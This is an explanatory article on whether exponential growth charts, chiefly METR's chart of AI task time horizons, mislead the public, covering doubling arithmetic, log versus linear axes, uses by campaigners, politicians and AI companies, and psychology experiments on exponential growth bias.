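# Exponential growth charts in public warnings about AI, and whether they mislead

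## What an exponential chart shows and what it would mean for one to mislead

An exponential growth chart plots a quantity that grows by the same factor in each equal period, so it doubles at a fixed interval. In warnings about AI, the quantity may be the computing power that goes into AI models, the number of people who use them, or the difficulty of the tasks the models complete. People who give these warnings often extend the curve past its last data point, to a year in which machines would do the work of most professionals or escape human control. Critics who say such charts mislead may mean that the data are poor, that growth will not follow the curve, or that viewers come away believing something the chart does not support. A chart can have any one of these faults without the others.

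The best-known chart of this kind comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models mainly on software tasks. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* calls the chart an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors.

### The arithmetic of doubling

One number fixes the speed of exponential growth: the doubling time, which is the time the quantity takes to double. If a quantity starts at y₀ and doubles every d days, its value after t days is

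y = y₀ × 2^(t/d)

and over a year it grows by

yearly factor = 2^(365/d).

A quantity that doubles every 365 days grows by a factor of 2 each year. If the doubling time is half as long, the yearly factor is 4, and if it is a quarter as long, the factor is 16. Small disagreements about the doubling time therefore lead to large disagreements about where a curve will be in five years.

METR's chart plots time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a fitted curve puts the model's chance of success at a stated level, usually 50%. A table published in January 2026 (METR 2026) lists GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, dates GPT-5's release to 7 August 2025, 877 days after GPT-4's. The horizon grew by a factor of 61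 between the two releases, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days. That is growth by a factor of about 5.5 per year.

Any two positive numbers give a doubling time, so this calculation doesn't test whether growth was exponential in between. The inputs are also uncertain, with METR's confidence intervals running from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. On the older set of tasks that METR used until January, the same two models scored 5.4 and 138 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 188 days, or growth by a factor of 3.8 per year.

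How fast the growth looks depends on the vertical axis. On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal amounts. If a chart 214 millimetres tall shows the two models at one millimetre per minute, GPT-4 sits 3.5 millimetres above the bottom and the other model sits at the top. An exponential curve between them reaches only 27 millimetres by the halfway date and climbs the upper half of the chart in the last 148 days. On a logarithmic (log) scale, equal distances represent equal multiples. At 36 millimetres per doubling, the same two points fit on a chart of the same height, but the line between them is straight and crosses the middle of the chart at the halfway date.

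In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reads a straight line on METR's log chart as exponential progress and a new point above the line as a sign of something faster. One such point is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee cautions that an interval this wide leaves open whether progress had sped up.

Growth that looks exponential may instead follow an S-curve or be superexponential. An S-curve rises almost exponentially at first, slows after its inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks, so the line bends upward even on a log scale. METR's trend lines give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Either superexponential growth or a single speed-up would produce that pattern. Epoch AI dates such a speed-up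 in its own data to April 2024.

The same AI models can improve exponentially on one measure and linearly on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) statistically combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. This is consistent with METR's exponential trend, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly. Nobody has shown that one unit of "capability" is more natural than the other.

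Extrapolation means extending a fitted trend beyond the data to make a forecast. If task length keeps doubling every 148 days from GPT-5's level, it reaches a 40-hour working week in January 2027 and a 2,000-hour working year in April 2029. With the figures from METR's older task set, the working-year date becomes August 2030. The formula gives these dates whether or not anything will keep the growth going.

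### Inputs, capability and adoption

Input charts show what goes into AI, such as chips, electricity and money. Capability charts, such as METR's, show what models can do in tests. Adoption charts show users, revenue or hours of use. Earlier technology booms had similar charts. The Indian Express cites Gordon Moore's observation that the density of components on a chip kept doubling, and the analyst Mary Meeker's slides on e-commerce and mobile phones, which moved markets during the internet boom.

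These quantities can grow at different rates within the same company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own). At list prices, the median researcher's daily usage reached $2,400 in October 2026, up 62% in a month. The agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. Someone who saw only the usage figures would misjudge how fast the agents were improving. The success rate also can't grow exponentially for long, because one more doubling would take it to 92% and a second would take it past 100%.

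Input charts have an advantage for forecasters because investors and chipmakers plan years ahead. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count trends in computing power among the few inputs with real predictive value. But a chart of computing power shows effort, and anyone using it still has to establish what that effort achieves.

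### From a chart to a warning

A warning that starts from a chart requires five steps. Somebody gathers data, fits a curve to them, extends the curve, identifies a level on the axis as dangerous, and argues that harm follows when AI reaches it. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, covers most of these steps in a few pages and includes caveats, so it is a fair example.

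The data come from METR and run up to 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. They are reliable only if the tasks and timings are sound. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the range that matters most for the newest models. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fits the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. This supports describing the growth over those six years as exponential.

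Extending the curve requires a further reason, such as evidence that money, chips and new training methods will keep coming, or a good record for similar forecasts. Fox writes that there is little evidence against the trend so far, and that if it continues, models will complete week-long tasks in 2028, month-long ones in 2029 and year-long ones in 2031. Those dates fit Fox's seven-month doubling time if a week is 168 clock hours. But METR's scale counts working time, and on the same trend models would complete 40-hour tasks more than a year sooner, in early 2027.

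Nothing on the axis marks where danger begins, and no measurement of AI models can settle where that mark should go. Fox suggests that once a model's horizon reaches a year, it could perhaps handle everything people can do in that field. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments should at least revisit their assumptions at a much lower threshold, when AI can complete several-week software projects by itself. A week and a year are 5.7 doublings apart, so at seven months per doubling, choosing one over the other as the threshold moves the projected date by more than three years.

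The next step in the argument is harm. Fox mentions labour market disruption and malicious actors who might use autonomous AI to create pathogens, and concludes that no government is prepared. The evidence for this step has to come from biology, economics and the state of the defences, since METR's tasks don't cover any of them. Sarma and colleagues treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages, and a survey of AI researchers that they cite suggests that experts place these stages far apart. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues say that the wording of the questions can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, which may explain part of the 69-year gap but hardly all of it.

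Evidence for one step is not necessarily evidence for the next. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance of holding. That is still a high probability when the harm is grave. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on the odds. On that view, a warning can be reasonable even if the forecast behind it is more likely wrong than right, as long as it is presented as a possibility. And if a chart fails to support a warning, that doesn't rule out the danger, because people may have other reasons to fear it.

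### Five questions to put to a chart

"Misleading" is too blunt a word for all this. Five narrower questions can each get an answer from evidence.

1. **Does the axis measure what the caption says?** Poleg publishes a version of METR's chart under the statement that the length of software work AI can complete "reliably" is growing exponentially. The note on the same page gives the success rate as 50%. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) tells its readers that the "amount of work" AI could do doubled eight times, but METR measures the length of single, coherent tasks, and counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

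2. **Does the curve fit better than its rivals?** The straight line and the hyperbola did worse on METR's data. The S-curve is harder to dismiss, since its early stretch looks exponential. METR sees no slowdown, and notes that with only that early stretch to go on, tiny changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings.

3. **Has extending it predicted well?** A good fit to the past can coexist with bad forecasts in either direction. The only check is to write the forecast down, wait, and compare.

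4. **Do readers take away a true belief?** *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, opens by conceding that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores is unclear. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* found that many people nevertheless took the study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complains that posts on social media stretched a result about software to tasks in general, which the paper had not done. METR's own staff share the worry: Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, on the "bunch of ways" in which people read too much into the graph.

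5. **Does the quantity bear on the risk claimed?** Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or threaten human existence. Fox takes the opposite view of the same axis. Much of AI research is software engineering, so a model that codes better than the best humans could speed up the making of its successors.

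METR's latest results show how an exponential could fit some AI capabilities very well and still be a poor guide to when AI will run a research programme. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, presents the new measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, while models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

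The formula also separates two complaints that critics tend to combine. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that projections from benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research now, and that the gap is widening. Present overstatement is an error in y₀. Naam estimates it at a factor of 33 for OpenAI's internal work, which is about five doublings. At 148 days per doubling, correcting for it would make the forecast's dates two years later and change nothing else. A widening gap means an error in d, which is more serious because the forecast's error then grows the further it is extended.

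Charts can also mislead by making people complacent. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts a forecast Cotra made in January 2026, based on METR's trend, that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative, though she did not take the noisy new figure literally. Viewers may also underestimate exponential growth by judging it as if it were closer to linear, a tendency called exponential growth bias.

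The end of a data series can also falsely reassure people. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Anyone who took the lack of higher points that summer as a sign that AI had plateaued would have been misreading a limit of the test.

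## How growth charts have been used in public warnings about AI

Long before there were charts of AI models, Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, was telling readers that exponential growth would surprise them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he retold the story of a chessboard with one grain of rice on the first square and twice as many on each square after it. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, repeats the story while criticizing the analogy. It puts the last square at over 18 quadrillion grains, but the correct number is 2⁶³, or about 9.2 quintillion, which is roughly 500 times as many.

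In a companion example, someone adds water to the empty bed of Lake Michigan and doubles the amount every 18 months. After 80 years the water is 40 feet deep, and five years later the lake is full. Calculating back from 40 feet gives a depth of about a millimetre after 60 years.

Kurzweil's book also plotted how much computing power $1,000 could buy over the twentieth century, and the line bent upward even on a log scale. He was mostly hopeful about where this trend would lead, but later speakers used the same kind of curve to frighten people.

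Brookings objects that exponential growth in a finite system cannot go on forever, and that nothing guarantees it will continue in AI even for the near future. The first point is true, but it doesn't establish when growth will stop. If the water in an empty Lake Michigan kept doubling until the lake was full, anyone living on the lakebed would be flooded before the growth stopped. A warning therefore depends on whether growth stops before or after it reaches the dangerous level.

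Brookings did offer evidence for an early stop to the growth, writing in July 2025 that large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) showed no sign of the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks later, and by February 2026 the highest time horizon METR had reported was more than three times GPT-5's.

### "The A.I. Dilemma"

On 9 March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma" to an invited audience that included people from the technology industry. They had founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit known for its campaign against the business model of social media. On its web page *The AI Dilemma*, the organisation claims that the talk has had 3.6 million views and informed briefings to state governors. These claims appear above an appeal for donations.

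Harris began by saying he wanted to give the audience a "more visceral way of experiencing the exponential curves" ahead. The growth claims that followed varied widely in quality.

The charts about adoption were the simplest. The number of people using AI image generators had gone from perhaps 100 to 10 million in little more than a year, and one graph showed that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook took four and a half years. Harris and Raskin used the graph to argue that companies were releasing AI to the public too fast. It suited that argument because they were objecting to the speed of release.

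The most specific claim about AI's abilities concerned theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. Raskin said that OpenAI's GPT models had none in 2018, barely any in 2019, the level of a four-year-old in 2020, that of a seven-year-old in January 2022 and almost that of a nine-year-old that November. He later said that everything so far had been "on the exponential curve". But these ages lie close to a straight line, rising by roughly two years per calendar year.

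Another chart had a horizontal line for human ability and a coloured line for each of several AI tests. Early on, AI took 20 years to reach the human line, but by 2020 it was matching humans on new tests about as fast as researchers could write them. This suggests that progress had sped up, but the time AI took to reach the line also depended on how hard people made each test, so the chart doesn't measure how fast AI was improving.

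Harris and Raskin then spoke of a "double exponential", in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Repeated doubling gives 2, 4, 8, 16, while a double exponential can give 2, 4, 16, 256. Their reason was that AI had begun to improve AI. Models could write some of their own training data, and OpenAI's transcription program Whisper could produce more by transcribing podcasts and videos. Another model had made 25% of the code it worked on 2.5 times faster.

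These feedback effects are real, but none of the examples gives a growth rate. If all the programs in the last example took equally long to run, their total running time fell once, by 15%. Raskin acknowledged that nobody had yet fully applied that method to AI's own code. He said that self-improvement was "going to get us into" a double exponential, and a few minutes later he described what it felt like to live in one.

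The speakers' best evidence that people underestimate AI progress came from a forecasting contest. In 2021, with $30,000 in prizes at stake, professional forecasters predicted that AI would reach 52% on a test of competition mathematics in four years. It passed 50% in less than one. The speakers chose this single question after the result was known, but the forecasters had recorded their prediction beforehand.

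The talk included caveats. Raskin said that progress "might tap out" and there could be an AI winter, a period when funding and progress decline. The two speakers set aside what they called the AGI apocalypse, in which an AI improves itself until nobody can control it, and praised what AI could do for medicine and science. But when Harris discussed phone scams that use cloned voices, he said only that the technology would keep going at an exponential rate.

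They asked only that companies slow the public release of LLMs while research continued. Their argument rested mostly on the claim that companies were releasing LLMs with abilities the companies had not discovered or understood, and it would still have held without the double exponential.

In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticizes the statement that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. The underlying survey had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%, and only 162 of them answered the question about control. Of those, 81 gave 10% or more. "Half" is therefore accurate for the people who answered, but applying it to AI researchers in general is a stretch. The question also asked about "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", not only extinction.

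Weiss-Blatt accuses the speakers of scare tactics and of treating software as a monster, but she barely criticizes their growth curves. She comes closest when she warns about Google's claim that one of its models had learned Bengali without training. Bengali was one of the model's training languages. Harris and Raskin had told a similar story about Persian, though they said the model had seen many languages.

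Two months after the talk, its two speakers returned to it in the Center for Humane Technology podcast episode *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023). They discussed five "myths" held by other people, including that the West could not slow down because of China, that AI is just a tool, and that fast release is the only way to make AI safe. The organisation's summary of the episode includes no correction to any of the talk's growth claims.

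### From a research paper to the Senate floor

METR's chart originally came with narrower claims. In its own summary of its March 2025 study, carried by the popular mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, METR reported that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled around every seven months for six years. If that trend continued, AI agents would in under a decade complete on their own a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

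The first specialists to discuss the chart argued about the slope of its trend line. One reader of the study's forum version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, favoured leaving out the models from before 2022, which by eye would shorten the doubling time to five or six months. On social media, as Marcus complained at the time, people left out that the chart covered only software tasks.

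Like Poleg, journalists were unclear about the success rate. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, explained that the measure could use a 50% success rate, then said in the next sentence that LLMs could "reliably complete" longer and longer tasks. The Indian Express's reprint of an April 2026 *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose also described the tasks as ones an agent could complete reliably.

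The mistake distorts the curve's height more than its steepness. Fox shows a version of the chart for 80% success, where the time horizons are shorter but the growth still looks exponential.

A teaching page called *METR Task Horizon Growth* contains a much larger error. It lists GPT-4 at 322 minutes and GPT-5 at 8,239 minutes, or 137 hours. METR's older set of tasks gave 5.4 and 138 minutes for the same models, which almost exactly match the page's figures if those are in seconds. Someone apparently mistook seconds for minutes, which made both models look 60 times more capable than METR found. The doubling time is still correct because both numbers are wrong by the same factor, so a student who checked only the slope would not notice the error.

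By the spring of 2026, people with opposite aims were using the chart. According to The Indian Express, optimists took it as proof that machines would soon have the skills of most professionals, some safety advocates took it as proof that catastrophe was close, and chief executives changed their strategies because AI might one day replace whole departments. The article adds that METR measures none of these things.

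Roose also asked METR's researchers how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, would begin in 2026. Their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%, a more than tenfold disagreement among the people who knew the chart best.

The chart's effect on investors is harder to establish. The Indian Express says it is perhaps only a slight exaggeration that the chart is holding up the world's stock markets, but gives no evidence from trading or investors. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) are more careful, saying in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart "presumably" convinced many people of AI's future returns.

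Some coverage kept the qualifications. Coast FM's broadcast report *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quotes a newsletter writer who wanted to kick and scream at readers that "it" was happening. The reporter then asks what "it" is and explains the 50% threshold. In the interview *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, METR's chief executive, Barnes, and her colleague Rein discuss how to read the chart.

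Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who won the Turing Award, presented the result in a TED talk on the catastrophic risks of AI. According to captions reproduced by the language-learning site Say It Like Native, he said of the tasks AI could complete that "it's getting better exponentially fast" and gave the doubling time as seven months.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont brought METR's chart into American politics. Neil Rathi wrote in a post from one of the senator's public meetings, "at a bernie town hall and he just mentioned the metr plot?" In a Senate speech titled *Artificial Intelligence* on 25 February 2026, Sanders named METR and said that the length of tasks AI can complete "is doubling roughly every 7 months—doubling."

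Sanders didn't say that the tasks were mostly software, that the success rate was 50%, or that the task lengths were how long the work takes people. A senator who heard only that sentence could easily have thought that AI systems now worked without error for twice as long as they had seven months earlier. His seven-month figure also understated the recent pace, because METR's trend since 2023 was already a doubling in a little over four months.

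Elsewhere in the speech, Sanders quoted several technology executives on the end of human work, asked whether they were exaggerating, and answered, "Perhaps." He was less careful with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the AI revolution would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Sanders multiplied the two figures and said the impact would be 100 times as great. Ten times the change in a tenth of the time is 100 times the change per year, but the total change is still only ten times as large.

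He concluded that Congress should temporarily ban new AI data centres to "give democracy a chance to catch up." He had made the same demand at Stanford University, where he said that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the speed of what was coming (Gambino, *‘Slow this thing down’*). Ro Khanna, the congressman who shared the stage with him, agreed about the danger but opposed the moratorium. Khanna wanted rules on renewable energy and water for the data centres.

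Most of Sanders's case for a moratorium did not depend on METR's chart. He also cited the $670 billion that four companies were spending on data centres that year, a study of falling employment among young workers, and Geoffrey Hinton's warning that humans could lose control of AI. The sentence citing METR contained his only measure of how fast AI itself was improving.

That September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his demand for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In a statement from his office, he justified the bill by the danger of systems that people cannot fully control. Congressman Greg Casar added an argument about growth without a chart, saying that in four years the world had gone from the first ChatGPT to models too powerful to control properly.

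### Warnings from companies that sell AI

Employees of AI companies have published some of the best-known arguments based on these curves. *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, a September 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser, compared public doubts about AI with the early response to Covid. Schrittwieser argued that people see a model make mistakes and conclude that models will never do the work well, even though what models can already do was science fiction a few years earlier. He thought a sudden stop would be extremely surprising, since performance had improved exponentially for years and in many industries.

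Covid is a good example of people failing to recognize exponential growth in time, but it doesn't support the idea that such growth continues, because infections stopped doubling. This was partly because people stayed at home once they understood what was happening. A warning about AI could also turn out to be wrong as a forecast because it persuaded people to act differently.

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic put the doubling time of time horizons at roughly four months and said that, if the trend held, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. It also reported that its model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Outsiders can compare the doubling time with METR's data, and it agrees well with the trend since 2023, but they can't check the figure for Claude's code in the same way.

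An AI company that uses a growth chart to warn the public also benefits commercially if people believe it. Customers can read the same chart as evidence that the product is getting better, and investors can read it as evidence that next year's model will be worth the money. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for higher time-horizon scores, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of sustaining the upward trend.

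This makes independent measurement valuable, though it doesn't make the numbers false, and people inside the companies may see a danger earlier than anyone else. METR gets its money mainly from philanthropies and takes none from the big AI companies, though it accepts free computing credits from them in exchange for helping test their models.

### A Keeling Curve for AI

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher who works on tools for measuring how models behave, makes the most developed case for showing governments such a chart. In *Building technology to drive AI governance* (Steinhardt, 2026), he argues that governments cannot regulate what they cannot measure. For example, infrared imaging made large methane leaks from oil and gas operations visible from space, and the European Union then required satellite-verified standards for imported fuel.

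Steinhardt's model for METR's chart of time horizons is the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air above Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which Charles David Keeling began in 1958. Governments learned from it that the concentration was rising and how fast, and Steinhardt counts it among the foundations of climate policy. He thinks time horizons could do the same for AI, because an agent that works alone for a week creates different problems from one that works for minutes. A government that followed the curve could decide in advance what to do at each level.

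Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, explains that METR's chart persuades people when others don't because its vertical axis is somewhat meaningful to outsiders and its trend is somewhat predictable. Most measures of AI progress lack one or the other. Sourbut is also frustrated that most viewers can take little from the chart except that the line goes up fairly straight.

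People who give these warnings also argue that the public reacts too late to exponential change. Harris and Raskin attribute this to evolution, saying that nothing on the savannah prepared people to perceive such curves. They offered no evidence for that explanation, but the argument for acting early doesn't depend on it. If a bill takes two years to pass and take effect, AI's time horizon would grow about elevenfold in that time if it doubled every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubled every four months. Lawmakers who wait until everyone can see the harm would be writing rules for models long out of date.

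Some evidence suggests the chart has given people more time to act. Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped set off calls for a slowdown, including from Bengio and Sanders, before the idea reached American front pages in the summer of 2026. How much it helped is uncertain, because in March 2023, two years before the chart existed, Bengio had already signed an open letter asking for a pause.

*The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) starts from Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Thompson adds that when a measure becomes a meme, "it gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision." His first example is the belief that METR measures how close AI is to taking over all human jobs. He still calls AI's progress incredible, and expects AI to be more chaotic than sceptics believe and less important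 to the economy than most of its boosters predict.

The words dropped between METR's paper and the Senate floor support his point. Each omission made the sentence easier to repeat. Every retelling included the doubling time, perhaps because it takes few words to state and needs no explanation.

The Keeling Curve withstands this kind of treatment better because a part per million of carbon dioxide is the same quantity in 2026 as it was in 1958, and any laboratory with the right instrument can check the measurement. METR's vertical axis, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, shows estimates that depend on the choice of tasks and on the statistical model that converts successes and failures into a time. GPT-5's time horizon rose by more than half when METR changed its tasks, although GPT-5 itself had not changed. Nguyen and Fithian also find that equal multiples on the axis may not represent equal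 gains in ability, though they do not dispute that the estimates have grown exponentially.

None of this disqualifies the chart. Governments set interest rates using inflation and unemployment figures, which are also estimates that get revised, and Steinhardt counts Covid testing as a successful measurement although it only estimated how far the virus had spread. But official statistics come with published methods and a known margin of error, and ministers are used to revisions. A senator who quotes METR's doubling time as an exact measurement will struggle to defend it when METR revises the figure.

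Steinhardt concedes that carbon dioxide was also a natural thing to track because scientists understood how emissions lead to warming, and he calls the right target for AI "less obvious". Keeling's measurements showed that the concentration of carbon dioxide was rising, but scientists needed physics developed separately over more than a century to predict how the rise would affect the climate. No comparable theory links longer software tasks to job losses or loss of control over AI.

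## Experiments on how people read exponential curves

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to guess far too low when extending an exponential series from its first values. Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first well-known experiments on it in 1975, and researchers have since studied it mostly with abstract numbers, money and epidemics.

### The first experiments

Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people five yearly values of a rising index and asked them to predict the value five years later. Ninety per cent gave less than half the correct value. Timmers and Wagenaar give an example of such a series in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*: 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before, and five steps later the series reaches 22,026.

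The answers fitted a simple formula. When the true series was y = e^(bx), people continued it as if it were

y = (α × e^(βb))^x

Here β is the share of the exponent that a person takes into account, and α is a factor close to 1 that varies from person to person. Both would be 1 for someone who extended the series perfectly. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1, a person continuing the example from 148 would reach 403 after five steps if they had seen numbers, and 181 if they had seen a graph.

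A β of 0.04 makes the expected doubling time 25 times as long as the real one. Someone who underestimated the growth in METR's curve by that much would expect the time horizon to take ten years to double instead of 148 days. The experiments therefore support Harris and Raskin's premise that people have poor intuitions about exponential curves.

According to the formula, people multiply by the same factor at every step, but the factor is too small. This differs slightly from the bias as people often describe it, which is mistaking exponential growth for linear growth. Another researcher, Jones, had proposed that people fit a simple curve to the numbers, in the extreme case a straight line.

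Timmers and Wagenaar argued against the idea that people think in straight lines, using an experiment on falling series with 35 students at Utrecht. A straight line through the early values of such a series falls much too steeply, so students who thought in straight lines would have exaggerated the decline. On most of the series, the typical student instead underestimated the decline, but by much less than people underestimate growth. The typical β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were about right.

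A falling series is probably easier to judge because most of the fall happens in the first few values, which leaves less to imagine. Timmers and Wagenaar suggested inverting rising statistics, for example by reporting how many litres of petrol a dollar buys instead of the price. Inverting the series also helped when people saw graphs, though less than when they saw numbers.

Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more of an exponential series did not help them extend it (*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, 1978). If the same is true of AI charts, adding new models to them doesn't make them easier to extend by eye.

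People have trouble extending exponential trends mostly because the line curves. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential ones. A log axis turns an exponential curve into a straight line, so it might reduce this error.

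### Reading a chart and extending it

During the Covid-19 pandemic, newspapers printed both linear and log charts, and researchers began to test which kind people understood better. The answer depended on what people had to do with the chart.

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, showed 95 students in Lithuania invented daily case numbers for Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland. Each student saw either a linear or a log axis, and all of them answered the same questions. These are the shares who answered correctly:

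| Question | Linear axis | Log axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which of two periods did Spain's daily cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

The linear axis was much better for reading past data. On day 6 the line on the log chart was halfway between the gridlines for 100 and 1,000, which means about 300 cases, but many students answered 500. When comparing two periods, 52% of the log group thought the rises were equal because the line had climbed the same distance in both. Anyone who makes that mistake on METR's log chart will think a rise from 6 to 12 hours adds no more time than a rise from 3 to 6 minutes. Computer science students did no better than language students, although they were more confident.

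The log axis was better for judging which path an outbreak would follow. The Czech outbreak resembled Spain's but had started later. The log axis made this similarity easy to see, while on the linear axis the Czech line still looked more like that of Finland, which had a much smaller outbreak.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in chart reading in a much larger sample, reported in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. They showed 2,074 Americans a chart of the country's total Covid deaths up to 18 April 2020, with either a linear or a log axis, and asked in which of two periods deaths had risen more. Their regression estimates imply that 84% answered correctly with the linear axis and 41% with the log axis. For an invented disease, which nobody could have read about in the news, the figures were 92% and 10%. Random guessing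 would have beaten 10%, so most of the log group probably read the axis as if it were linear.

Students had trouble predicting a specific number with either axis. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues asked them for the number of new Czech cases on day 10. The correct answer was 640. With the linear axis, language students guessed 282 on average and computer science students 414. Students who saw the log axis guessed too high. Earlier work they cite found such overestimates with smooth curves but not with noisy data, so overestimation may be less of a problem on AI charts, where the points are scattered.

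In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues explained log axes to 122 volunteers before testing them. The volunteers saw the first 20 days of several invented outbreaks and estimated the number of cases on day 30. For the two slowest outbreaks, which grew by an average of 31% and 34% a day, estimates were more accurate with a log axis than with a linear one. For the three faster ones, the log axis clearly helped only when the linear axis ran to 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, which flattened the visible part of the curve. Extending the log axis in the same way made no difference.

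In the American study, by contrast, the linear group predicted more accurately. Romano and colleagues asked participants to predict the death toll a week ahead, and counted an answer as accurate if it fell within the 95% interval of their own statistical forecast. They estimated that 41% of the linear group and 30% of the log group were accurate, and the log group predicted more deaths. Unlike Hutzler's volunteers, these participants had received no explanation of log axes.

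A more important difference is probably that American deaths were no longer growing exponentially. They rose from 39,014 to 54,256 over the week, or by about 2,200 a day. The researchers' forecasting model, which in effect extends the latest slope in a straight line, came within 3% of the final total. Readers of the linear-scale chart could also have done well by extending the end of the curve with a ruler.

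People forecast growth better when the chart's axis turns the correct forecast into a straight line, because they are good at extending straight lines. A log axis does this for growth that stays exponential, and a linear axis does it for growth that has become linear. But someone has to choose the axis before the outcome is known. People disagree about whether growth in AI will stay exponential, and a log chart makes it easiest to imagine that it will.

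### Worry and support for policy

People who use charts in warnings usually want to change readers' opinions as well as their forecasts, but there is much less evidence that the choice of axis changes their opinions.

In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. One group saw Canada's total cases on a linear axis, another on a log axis, and a third saw no chart. Support for staying at home was practically the same in all three groups, and so were expectations about when people could go back to work, although the researchers had thought the steep linear curve might alarm people more.

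Charts may still be able to change opinions. More than half of the Canadians already gave the stay-at-home policy 10 out of 10, so their support could not rise. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people had either made up their minds or already seen plenty of such charts, but the researchers could not tell which.

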